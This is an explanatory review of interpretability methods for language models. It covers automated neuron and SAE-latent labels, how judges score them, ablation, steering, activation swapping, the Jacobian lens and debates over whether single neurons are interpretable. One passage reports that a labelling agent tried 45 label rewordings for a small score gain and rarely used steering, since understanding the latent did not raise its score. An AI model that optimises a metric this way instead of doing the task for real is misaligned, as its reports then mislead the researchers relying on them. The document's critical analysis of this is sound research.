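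Parkhamchuk and Payne compared an agent with the standard Delphi pipeline and with human interpretability researchers. They first read Delphi's labels for 50 latents in Gemma 2 2B and judged 19 of them inadequate. Seven didn't match the range of texts on which the latent fired, and seven left out that the latent was mainly about the model's next word. Two were wrong, including one that described a latent for tokens ending in "u" as detecting "short substrings". The other three were too unclear or wordy to be useful.

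Their agent could write test sentences, sample the whole activation range and steer the model. The human experts had similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged the labels for 27 latents. The embedding score in the table comes from a test that needs less compute. It converts labels and excerpts into vectors and checks whether activating excerpts are closer to the label than other excerpts are.

| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
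|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The headline comparison of 58%, 82% and 84% exaggerates the gap because it compares the experts' detection score with the average scores of the other two. The experts still did much worse on two of the three tests and had the best label for only one latent.

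For one latent, Delphi's label was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and specified which word in each phrase activates the latent. It scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that judges struggle to apply long labels with qualifications, and that many latents have no simple description. They regard the results as weak evidence that the quality of SAE latents limits the scores.

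The "so far" example is better evidence about the judge than about the latent. The expert's label includes everything in Delphi's, so a judge that applied it correctly should have recognised the same excerpts. The agent's behaviour also suggests a problem with the scores. On one latent, it tried 45 rewordings of a label for a gain of about 2%, without investigating the latent further. It rarely used steering, because understanding a latent's effects didn't raise the score. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

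In 2023, human labels scored higher than GPT-4's. In later work by Choi and colleagues, automated labels averaged 0.61 against 0.55 for a human expert, although the expert wrote about three labels per neuron and the program chose from 25. Automated labels are now good enough for searching through large numbers of units. The lower human scores don't show that automated labels are more accurate, since a more complete label can score lower with current judges.

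### Models that describe activations directly

All of these methods infer a label from excerpts. Alternatively, a model can describe its own activations. In one version, which Paulo and colleagues discuss as a potentially cheaper option, a researcher asks the model what a placeholder word means and inserts the latent's direction into the residual stream at that token. The model then continues the text as if the placeholder had the latent's meaning.

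Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, are trained to make such descriptions more informative. One model turns an activation vector into text, and a second model tries to reconstruct the vector from the text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to contain information about the vector. The text describes the whole vector, though, and a single latent may account for only a small part of it.

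In a small test on 40 latents from Gemma 3 27B, a language model used each latent's five strongest examples to write one set of labels from these descriptions and another from ordinary excerpts. Both sets scored close to chance at detection and fuzzing on the next ten examples, which were mixed with texts that activated other latents. One latent's label mentioned Redbubble, a website for selling printed products, because the top three examples did, but the fourth example was about a shop that sold honey and the eighth was about an Indian bandit.

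The ordinary labels failed too, so this result is not specific to natural language autoencoders. Delphi's labels scored about 80% in similar tests on Gemma 2 2B, which shows how much scores depend on the set-up. Five top examples are probably too few, and these latents may also be harder to describe. Direct descriptions could still suggest useful hypotheses, particularly for patterns whose excerpts have no obvious theme, but labels based on them need the same tests as any others.

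### What a high score leaves open

A high score shows that a language model acting as judge can use the label to predict where the pattern fires, at least on the texts in the test. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, warn that the score may partly reflect the judge's own skill at spotting patterns. A capable judge might guess well even from a vague label. One way to check is to give the judge a different unit's label. If the score stays high, the original label wasn't contributing much.

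Even a label that predicts every firing may not name what the network represents. In an extreme case, the latents in random networks scored almost as well as those in trained ones, although a random network hasn't learned any concepts. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on every full stop. The label "full stops" would get a perfect score on any of these measures, but later layers might use the neuron to predict that the next word needs a capital letter, or to count sentences. More excerpts can't show which, because the neuron fires in the same places either way.

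A low score can also be misleading. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The text before these words shares no simple property, so the latent's label scored only 0.6 at detection. A researcher who kept only high-scoring latents would have discarded it, even though its effect on the output is easy to name.

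## Testing whether the network uses the pattern

A label can also correctly predict every time a pattern fires even if the network doesn't use the pattern. Suppose neuron D adds its output only to the third entry of the residual stream, and every later layer gives that entry a weight of zero. D would still fire for Colorado, and a probe could read the concept from it, but the model would write the same text without it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a pattern like this to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

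A network can contain a pattern but barely use it for a given task. In the two Qwen2.5 models that Khan and colleagues studied, for example, judging sentiment depended very little on the emotion directions. To find out whether a network uses a pattern, a researcher has to change the pattern while the network runs and see what happens to the output. The three usual ways to do this are ablation, steering and swapping, and each needs its own comparison.

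### Ablation

To ablate a neuron, a researcher sets its activation to zero. To ablate a direction v of length 1, the researcher removes the part of the activation vector h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Suppose a model is given the text "Denver is the capital of" and scores three candidates for the next word. Neuron D has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation adds 1 to the score of "Colorado". Each word's probability is proportional to eˢ, where s is its score.

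| | Score of "Colorado" | Score of "Utah" | Score of "Texas" | Probability of "Colorado" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 4 | 2 | 1 | 84% |
| D set to zero | 1 | 2 | 1 | 21% |
| Random vector subtracted | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 80% |

Ablating D makes "Utah" the most likely word. Any disturbance can make a model worse, so for comparison, the researcher also subtracts a random vector of the same length as the one D contributed (last row). Ablating a random direction would be too weak a comparison, because it usually removes very little of the activation vector.

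The researcher should also ablate D on text that has nothing to do with Colorado. If this harms the model's predictions on recipes just as much as on text about Colorado, D does something more general. The Arabic-script latent passed a similar check, since ablating it harmed predictions of Arabic characters but not of the full stop.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero can put the network in a state it never normally enters. Neuron C in the Colorado search, for example, had an activation of 6 or 7 on every sentence. Replacing the activation with its average avoids this problem and still removes any information it carried about which sentence the model is processing.

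### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead of removing it:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. If pushing along D's direction makes the model mention Colorado in a text about something else, the direction can produce the concept as well as track it. Emotion vectors passed this test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where pushing along them shifted the model's choices between activities.

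A random direction of equal length is the minimum control, but it may disturb the output much less than a meaningful direction does. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, therefore used several controls. The tested intervention produced 11 corrections, while a random direction, the direction for an unrelated token, and a third control direction produced none. The third control disturbed the output as much as the tested intervention did, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the corrections.

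### Swapping activations between two inputs

A researcher can also run the network on two texts and copy an activation from one run into the other. Suppose D has an activation of 3 on "Denver is the capital of" and 0 on "Salt Lake City is the capital of". If the network uses D, copying the 3 into the second run should make "Colorado" a more likely next word, and copying the 0 into the first run should make it less likely.

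For comparison, copying D's activation from another text about Colorado should change very little, and so should copying an unrelated neuron's activation between the Denver and Salt Lake City texts.

Both values of D occur naturally, which is an advantage over steering. The network's overall state may still be unusual, because D indicates Colorado while the rest of the network continues to process Salt Lake City.

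### Input labels and output labels

A pattern can have two correct labels. The input label describes the texts that make it fire, and the output label describes what it makes the network write. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on text about competition in business and promotes words about war. Neither label explains much alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

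The researchers compared three ways to write labels. The first used the texts that most strongly activated a pattern. The second used the logit lens, which multiplies the pattern's direction by the matrix that converts the last layer's output into token scores, then lists the highest-scoring tokens. The third amplified the pattern while the model processed random prompts and listed the tokens whose scores changed most.

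They then tested the labels on both sides:

- For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the pattern according to the label and five that should not. The label passed if the first group had the higher average activation.
- For the output test, the researchers generated text while amplifying the pattern, and two more sets of text while amplifying two random features. A judge model had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

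On the input test, labels from activating texts passed for about 86% of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 71% and 74% for the two kinds of output-based label. Output-based labels did better on the output test for SAE latents in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, passing 57% and 55% of the time, compared with 49% for labels from activating texts. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. The output scores are still not far above guessing, which suggests that many of these latents have effects that are hard to put into words.

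*Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to indirect effects. A direction may barely change the token scores directly but cause a later layer to change them, and the logit lens misses this indirect effect.

### Choosing features by their effects

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that a latent with the right input label is often a poor choice for steering a model. They gave each latent two scores, both based on its top 20 tokens under the logit lens. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly increased the latent's activation while the model processed the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measured how likely the best-ranked token on the list became.

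A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fired on the word "primary". Its input score was 0.82 and its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

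High input scores were common in the first half of the network, and high output scores were common in the last third. Few latents scored high on both. A researcher who labels an early latent from its top examples may therefore describe it correctly but learn little about what it makes the model write.

Arad and colleagues then discarded latents with low output scores. With the strictest cutoff, the average number of tokens from a latent's list in the steered texts rose from between 0.5 and 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Keeping random subsets of the same size made no real difference. Some of the increase is expected, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

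A benchmark called AxBench provides more independent evidence, because it rates whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, latents filtered by their effects scored 0.546, nearly three times the 0.191 reported for SAEs in the original AxBench paper. But when Arad and colleagues reran the test without filtering, they got 0.293, so filtering improved the score by a factor of about 1.9 rather than nearly three. In a later layer, it raised the score only from 0.387 to 0.470. Asking the model for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both layers.

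### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The method starts from effects on the output, finding for each token in the vocabulary a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry here shows how much one number in the last layer's residual stream would change if a researcher slightly increased one number in an earlier layer. These slopes differ from text to text, so the researchers average them over 1,000 prompts. Within each prompt, they also average over every token position where the change could be made and every position from there onwards that it could affect. The result is one table, J, for each layer.

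The averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally disposes the model to say from its effect in one particular context. Suppose directions p and q have these effects on the score of "Colorado" in two texts:

| Direction | Effect in text 1 | Effect in text 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| q | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

The lens associates p with "Colorado" but gives no weight to q, even though q has the larger effect in both texts.

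To turn an activation vector h into words, the researchers skip all the remaining layers and use the average table instead:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is the matrix that scores tokens after the last layer, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives a short list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the activation unchanged. Using it means assuming that a direction has the same meaning in every layer.

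For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes "spider", a word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8".

### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

To test whether the model uses "spider" to reach its answer, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues swapped the strengths of "spider" and "ant". For example, if the two directions were perpendicular and the activation vector had a component of 5 along "spider" and 1 along "ant", the swap would change these to 1 and 5 and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "6", the number of legs on an ant.

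On 50 prompts with an unspoken step like this, the swap produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the unspoken concept took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer. That is hard to explain if the "spider" direction worked only because it overlapped with the direction for "8".

The researchers also used differences between average activations, instead of the lens, to find directions for the unspoken concepts. They split each direction into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The success rate for the remainder fell to 6% when they held the relevant J-lens directions at their normal values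 so that later layers could not rebuild the concept there.

The clearest evidence that firing differs from use comes from eight passages whose language the text never named. For one in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts whether the researchers asked the model to name the language, answer a question about it, continue the passage or spot a sentence in another language. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French":

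| Task | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | "French" instead of "Spanish" |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | Still correct |

The model must represent Spanish somehow to continue writing it, but it doesn't rely on this direction to do so. A claim that a network uses a pattern therefore has to specify the task. A researcher who tested only the continuation would conclude that the model doesn't use the direction, while one who tested only the author question would conclude that it does.

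### Outside tests of the lens

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the method in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He and two colleagues replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, although some effects were weak. On questions with an unspoken step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so this test did not confirm that the model used the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and he thinks mistakes or a weaker model could be the reason. He finds the original evidence persuasive overall, but he expects false positives and thinks the lens is better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

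*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports more negative results. The logit lens predicted the model's next token better than the J-lens did in all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models are tiny by current standards, and the logit lens works unusually well on them. Predicting the next token also differs from finding a concept like "spider" that the model never writes. But the J-lens also did worse on later tokens, so its advantages may not extend to small models.

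A more basic concern is that an average Jacobian may not resemble the Jacobian for any actual text, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. They show that the lens favours directions with large effects that stay similar across contexts and token positions, and they confirm this in four open models. Direction q in the example above does not meet this condition. The absence of a word from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

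The lens also has only one direction per token, so a concept that needs several tokens, such as "prompt injection", shows up in pieces or not at all. In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* shows that this is partly due to how the J-lens is calculated. When the slopes were calculated differently, "Italy" became the top word on the token "Verona" around layer 5, where the J-lens had ranked it below 1,000th. On most of the models tested, ablating the new directions also reduced accuracy more than ablating the J-lens directions. In preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that some token positions add so much noise that leaving them out of the average improves the readouts.

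### Pushing every neuron in Qwen3-8B

All of these studies looked at selected features or prompts. The Neuron Persona Library's survey, from October 2026, covers all 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B. Each neuron was pushed once up and once down, and the model gave one reply to "Who are you?" each time. Normally, the model answers that it is Qwen, a language model from Alibaba Cloud. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, pushing up neuron 271 in layer 7 produced "I am a smallpox virus."

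This shows that changing a single neuron can alter what the model says about itself, but it doesn't show that neuron 271 represents smallpox. The first push added a vector 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream vector at that layer. If the two vectors are perpendicular, their sum is about 1.6 times the typical length. The model rescales the sum before the next block processes it, which shrinks the original vector to about 62% of its normal size. If a reply was incoherent, the survey used weaker pushes, down to 0.5 times the typical length, and kept the strongest that gave a coherent reply.

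The survey also used only one prompt, and a neuron may have a different effect on others. Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted and described the replies, and nobody checked its labels. The replies are also sensitive to rounding. In a rerun of 580 clear cases in three batch layouts, 536 (92%) reproduced, and less clear cases may reproduce less often. The survey didn't test random directions of the same length, so it is unclear how many of the unusual identities depend on the particular neuron. The library is therefore most useful as a source of candidate output labels, which researchers would need to test with weaker pushes and other prompts.

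### Pushes beyond the normal range

The survey illustrates a general objection to steering. Strong steering can create activations that never occur in ordinary use, so the result may show how the network breaks down rather than how it normally works. The repeated "school" in the test by Arad and colleagues looks like such a breakdown.

Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping the push within the range that the pattern reaches on real text, or by swapping in a value from another text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues adjusted the strength of each push so that different features changed the model's next-token predictions by the same amount. Reporting results at several strengths also helps. The effect is more credible if the concept appears gradually as the push grows from small to moderate than if it appears only just before the text becomes incoherent.

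### When other units compensate

Ablation has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a real contribution. Suppose a later neuron, E, also raises the score of "Colorado", but only to the extent that D falls short of 3:

E = max(0, 3 − D)

| | D | E | Total added to "Colorado" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| D set to zero | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D set to zero, E held at its normal value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

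Ablating D has no effect on the output, even though D normally supplies the entire contribution. Holding E at its normal value while ablating D reveals D's contribution. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used the same method to stop later layers from rebuilding a concept along the J-lens directions.

An ablation can also fail because the researcher's direction is only approximately right, so part of the concept remains. Nanda raises this problem for the J-lens and warns that pushing harder in the negative direction also amplifies the error. A large drop after ablation, compared with a suitable control, is therefore good evidence that the network uses the pattern, but the absence of a drop is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

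### Selective neurons that hardly matter

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues ablated units in image-recognition networks and found that a unit's selectivity for one class of image was a poor guide to how much the network's accuracy depended on that unit. This was early evidence that the units with the clearest labels are not necessarily the most important to the network's performance. Arad and colleagues' finding that SAE latents rarely have both high input scores and high output scores suggests the same about latents.

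However, average performance is the wrong measure for a rare concept. In the example with Denver, ablating D raised the loss on the correct word by about 1.4. If ablation has that effect on 200 tokens in every 100,000 and no effect on the rest, the average loss rises by only about 0.003. D could be essential for text about Colorado but appear useless overall, so researchers should measure the effect of ablation on texts where the concept matters.

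### One direction, four tasks

A steering experiment can succeed and still mislead researchers about what a direction means. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that makes a language model do four different tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. The direction stays the same, and only the steering strength determines the task. In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer for one task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

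A simple network shows how the first result is possible. Suppose a push of strength x adds max(0, x − 1) to one word's score and max(0, 3x − 9) to another's. At a strength of 2, the scores rise by 1 and 0, so the first word gains more. At a strength of 6, they rise by 5 and 9, so the second word gains more. The direction of the push is the same in both cases, but later neurons with different thresholds respond differently.

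This is evidence against treating every direction as a single concept that gets stronger as the vector gets longer. One could reply that Hewitt's vectors are artificial because training searched for them specifically, whereas a difference of means or an SAE latent comes from the network's own activations. Hewitt answers that averages of activations are odd objects too, and that anyone who relies on this distinction should define "natural" precisely enough to exclude the counterexamples.

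The reply has some merit, since the experiments show that such directions exist but not that they are common among the directions researchers label. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly. But a researcher can't assume that a given direction is one of them. If pushing a direction at one strength makes a model write about Colorado, that supports the output label "Colorado" at that strength, but researchers still need to test the label at other strengths.

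## Whether single neurons can be labelled

A researcher can run every one of these tests on a single neuron as easily as on a direction. Neurons also come with the model, so nobody has to train a dictionary, choose its size or check whether another random seed would have produced different latents. Most researchers trained dictionaries anyway, because they believed few neurons had a meaning simple enough to label. In 2026 several groups argued that this belief was wrong, at least for current language models.

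### The early ratings

Elhage and colleagues stated the usual view in 2022 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal for interpretability research. They wrote that some neurons match a clean feature of the input, but that this seems to be rare in large language models.

Two results from 2023 appeared to confirm that most single neurons are hard to label. In the first, a member of Bricken and colleagues' team rated 162 neurons and SAE latents from a small one-layer model, after reading examples from across each one's activation range. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The latents scored much higher. The second result came from the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to Cammarata, who started the project, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

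The OpenAI figure is the weaker evidence. A neuron with a clear meaning would still fail if GPT-4 wrote a bad label or poorly simulated the neuron's activations from a good one, and later work by Choi and colleagues showed how much the simulator matters. Bricken and colleagues used the same rater and the same scale for neurons and latents, so their comparison is harder to dismiss. But their transformer had only 512 neurons, all in one layer, and mixing several concepts in one neuron may be less common in a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons.

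The evidence was never entirely one-sided, since Gurnee and colleagues had found some apparently dedicated neurons in middle layers in the same year.

### Comparisons in image models

The largest test with human judges is in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024), which collected 16,835 answers from 481 people about two image-recognition networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit, nine contrasting images, and two more images. The participant had to pick which of these two also strongly activated the unit. This is easy if the first nine images share an obvious visual pattern, and close to guessing if they have little in common.

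Half of the conditions used neurons and half used learned directions. The researchers compared each of the 80 neurons per network with its own learned direction. To find that direction, they took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and applied non-negative matrix factorisation. Like a sparse autoencoder, this method rewrites activations as a sum of directions, but it allows no negative numbers. It gave ten directions, and the researchers kept the one that was strongest in the most images.

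People recognised the pattern more reliably for directions than for neurons, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers. Colin and colleagues found a semantic confound in the usual form of this test, but when they controlled for it, the directions still did better.

The result is good evidence that many neurons in these networks mix patterns that a direction can separate. The comparison slightly favours directions, though, because a neuron is judged on all of its top images and a direction only on their most common theme. Nine other directions cover the remaining themes, and participants weren't asked whether those made sense.

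The researchers also measured how closely the learned directions line up with single neurons. For a direction d over p neurons, with no negative weights:

alignment = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights and ‖d‖₂ is the direction's length. With four neurons, (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1 because it is a single neuron, and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0. The direction (3, 4, 0, 0) scores (2 − 7/5) / 1 = 0.6. The directions in ResNet50 were less aligned with neurons than those in VGG16. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16 when people judged directions, but this difference did not appear in a comparison based on neurons.

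Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, reached a similar conclusion about AlexNet, another image network. They compared neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and found that the most important components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than the most important neurons. In a user study, they showed participants a visualisation in its correct order and a shuffled version, and asked which changed coherently from left to right. On average, participants did better at this with components than with neurons in every layer.

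Principal components are at right angles to one another, and a layer never has more of them than it has neurons, so the AlexNet result does not depend on superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists features at right angles that don't line up with single neurons as one of three ways neurons can mix features without superposition. For example, two neurons could store two features as the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). If both features are present at strength 1, the neurons' activations are (0.2, 1.4). Summing these activations, with each direction's numbers as the weights, recovers exactly 1 and 1. Each neuron responds to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other. A researcher needs to rotate the axes but doesn't need a dictionary larger than the layer.

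All three networks classify photographs and date from 2016 or earlier, so their neurons may be a poor guide to those of a current language model.

### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons it takes to explain one behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, and whether it takes fewer SAE latents. The behaviour was making a verb agree with its subject, such as following "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". They measured it as m, the correct verb's score minus the wrong verb's.

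They then kept a small set of units, called a circuit, and replaced every other unit's activation with its average. A good circuit preserves the behaviour by itself:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m normally − m with nothing)

"Nothing" means that all the units are set to their averages. Suppose m is normally 5, falls to 1 with nothing, and is 4.8 with only the circuit. Faithfulness is then (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. The second measure, completeness, sets the circuit's units to their averages and leaves the rest of the network alone. If m drops to 1.2, completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05. A low value is good here because it means the rest of the network can't do the task without the circuit.

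About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect values on both measures, counting the same neuron at two tokens as two units. Circuits built from SAE latents were no smaller.

Earlier studies had favoured autoencoders for two reasons. First, they compared latents with the entries of the MLP's output vector, which aren't neurons and need far larger circuits. Second, they chose units differently. Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one by one is too slow, so researchers estimate each neuron's importance by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by the slope of m. If the activation rises from 1 to 4 and the slope is 0.5, the estimate is 1.5. The slope varies along the way, so the standard method, integrated gradients, averages it over several steps, which is slow and can be inaccurate in deep networks. With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits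 than latents. That gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for the sentence at hand and needs only one pass.

This removes one argument for dictionaries, that only they can explain a behaviour with few parts. Neurons also have the advantage of being the network's own parts, whereas a dictionary leaves a reconstruction error that nobody can interpret. But all 200 neurons could matter for agreement and still be impossible to describe. The sentences also came from just four templates. A second experiment is more relevant to labels. It used questions that require the model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented particular steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and steering them changed the answer.

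### Growth into related territory

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in October 2026, based partly on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. The audits treat the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate poles. In these audits, roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Results were similar in models with up to trillions of weights.

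On this account, most of the remaining mixtures come from the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". It later detected "diy" as well, and eventually the full phrase "do it yourself", in which those two letters never appear side by side. Cammarata calls this process recursive generalization. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably think it combined unrelated things. Under superposition, a network puts features together merely because they rarely interfere, so there is no reason for one to lead to the next. Records of a neuron at different stages of training could therefore help to decide between the two explanations.

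Cammarata also re-examines the evidence from InceptionV1, the image network with the neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a car detector in it that seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network stored the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it, which became known as superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit that fits this pattern. This is a serious objection to the example, because features in superposition are useful to a network only if a later part of it can separate them.

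Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, which Cammarata blames on problems with the architecture and weak research tools. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. These results count against the idea that unrelated features share neurons because a network is short of space, since the smallest networks should then have been the hardest to interpret.

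That is the best evidence in the essay, but it depends on one researcher's judgement of what is legible, and Cammarata presents the whole argument as an informal working hypothesis. The results from Colin and colleagues also don't fully fit it. The directions in ResNet50 were less closely aligned with neurons than those in VGG16, even though ResNet50 has skip connections, one of the best-known ways of helping deep layers learn, and VGG16 has none. Better architecture may have made InceptionV1's neurons more legible without doing the same for every network.

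### Predicting when a neuron fires

The companion paper from Tigges and colleagues, published in November 2026, has the most detailed measurements. It covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and describes three ways neurons could have proved useless as units of study. Single neurons might have had no identifiable role, their strong activations might have had nothing in common, or no description might have been precise enough to predict those activations.

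To find a neuron's role, the researchers looked at the text that activated it and, for each strong activation, traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected. They then grouped activations with similar connections into modes, so two texts that look unrelated can belong to one mode if the network processes them the same way. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare "tornado" mode. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

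Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on each token raised the loss by 2.9%, which is the first of their headline figures. If the loss started at 2.00, it would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. On average, then, the model predicts only slightly worse without those activations. The effect could still be large on rare text, as it would be if neuron D mattered only when Colorado came up.

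The second figure is a detection score. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the negative examples were random text. Random passages are easy to rule out, like the recipes in the search for neuron D, so a label that is much too broad could still score very well. A judge with a high score can also be wrong about most of the passages it picks if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose the judge is right about 95% of passages of each kind, and the neuron fires strongly in one passage in a hundred. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge correctly picks 95 and wrongly picks 495, so only 16% of its picks are correct.

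The third test is stricter because it requires predicting the strength of each activation. The researchers ablated a neuron, which worsened the network's predictions, and then replaced its activations with ones that a model had simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.10 and the best possible simulation could undo only 0.08 of that, then 73% means undoing about 0.058, or 58% of the total increase. Even so, a vague description could hardly achieve this, since the simulated values have to be close enough to the real ones for the rest of the network to use them.

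The descriptions also helped a model write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. So the descriptions apply beyond the passages they were based on, at least to texts that cause stronger firing.

Nearly all of this concerns strong activations, meaning those above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which leaves out 94% of each neuron's activations. The researchers can cite the ablation result as a reason for ignoring the rest, but the ablation ranks different neurons against each other on one token, while the percentiles rank one neuron's activations across many tokens. An activation in the top 3% for a neuron with a small range could therefore be among the weakest in its layer, and an activation that the percentiles exclude could be among the strongest. The results support labels of the form "when this neuron fires strongly, the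 text is about Colorado". They don't establish what a moderate activation means, and testingthewaters also questions whether the descriptions hold on unfamiliar kinds of text.

### Labels for what a neuron writes

Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows programme, also from November 2026, address the question by examining neurons' outputs. Each neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these output vectors with the Jacobian lens and tested the results by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

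They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. What makes a neuron fire can differ from what it outputs. Their example is the neuron that promotes "John" as the name of both a password cracker and a Gospel writer. Its inputs look like an arbitrary mixture of computer security and the Bible, but it has a single effect on the output. The automated label that Choi and colleagues had published for it, based on what makes it fire, doesn't mention John.

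The 1% figure covers only what the lens can detect, and the lens could miss a second concept that has no single-word name. The figure also covers only what a neuron adds on one occasion. If a neuron adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when its activation is negative, it never adds both at once, but a researcher would still have to give it two labels.

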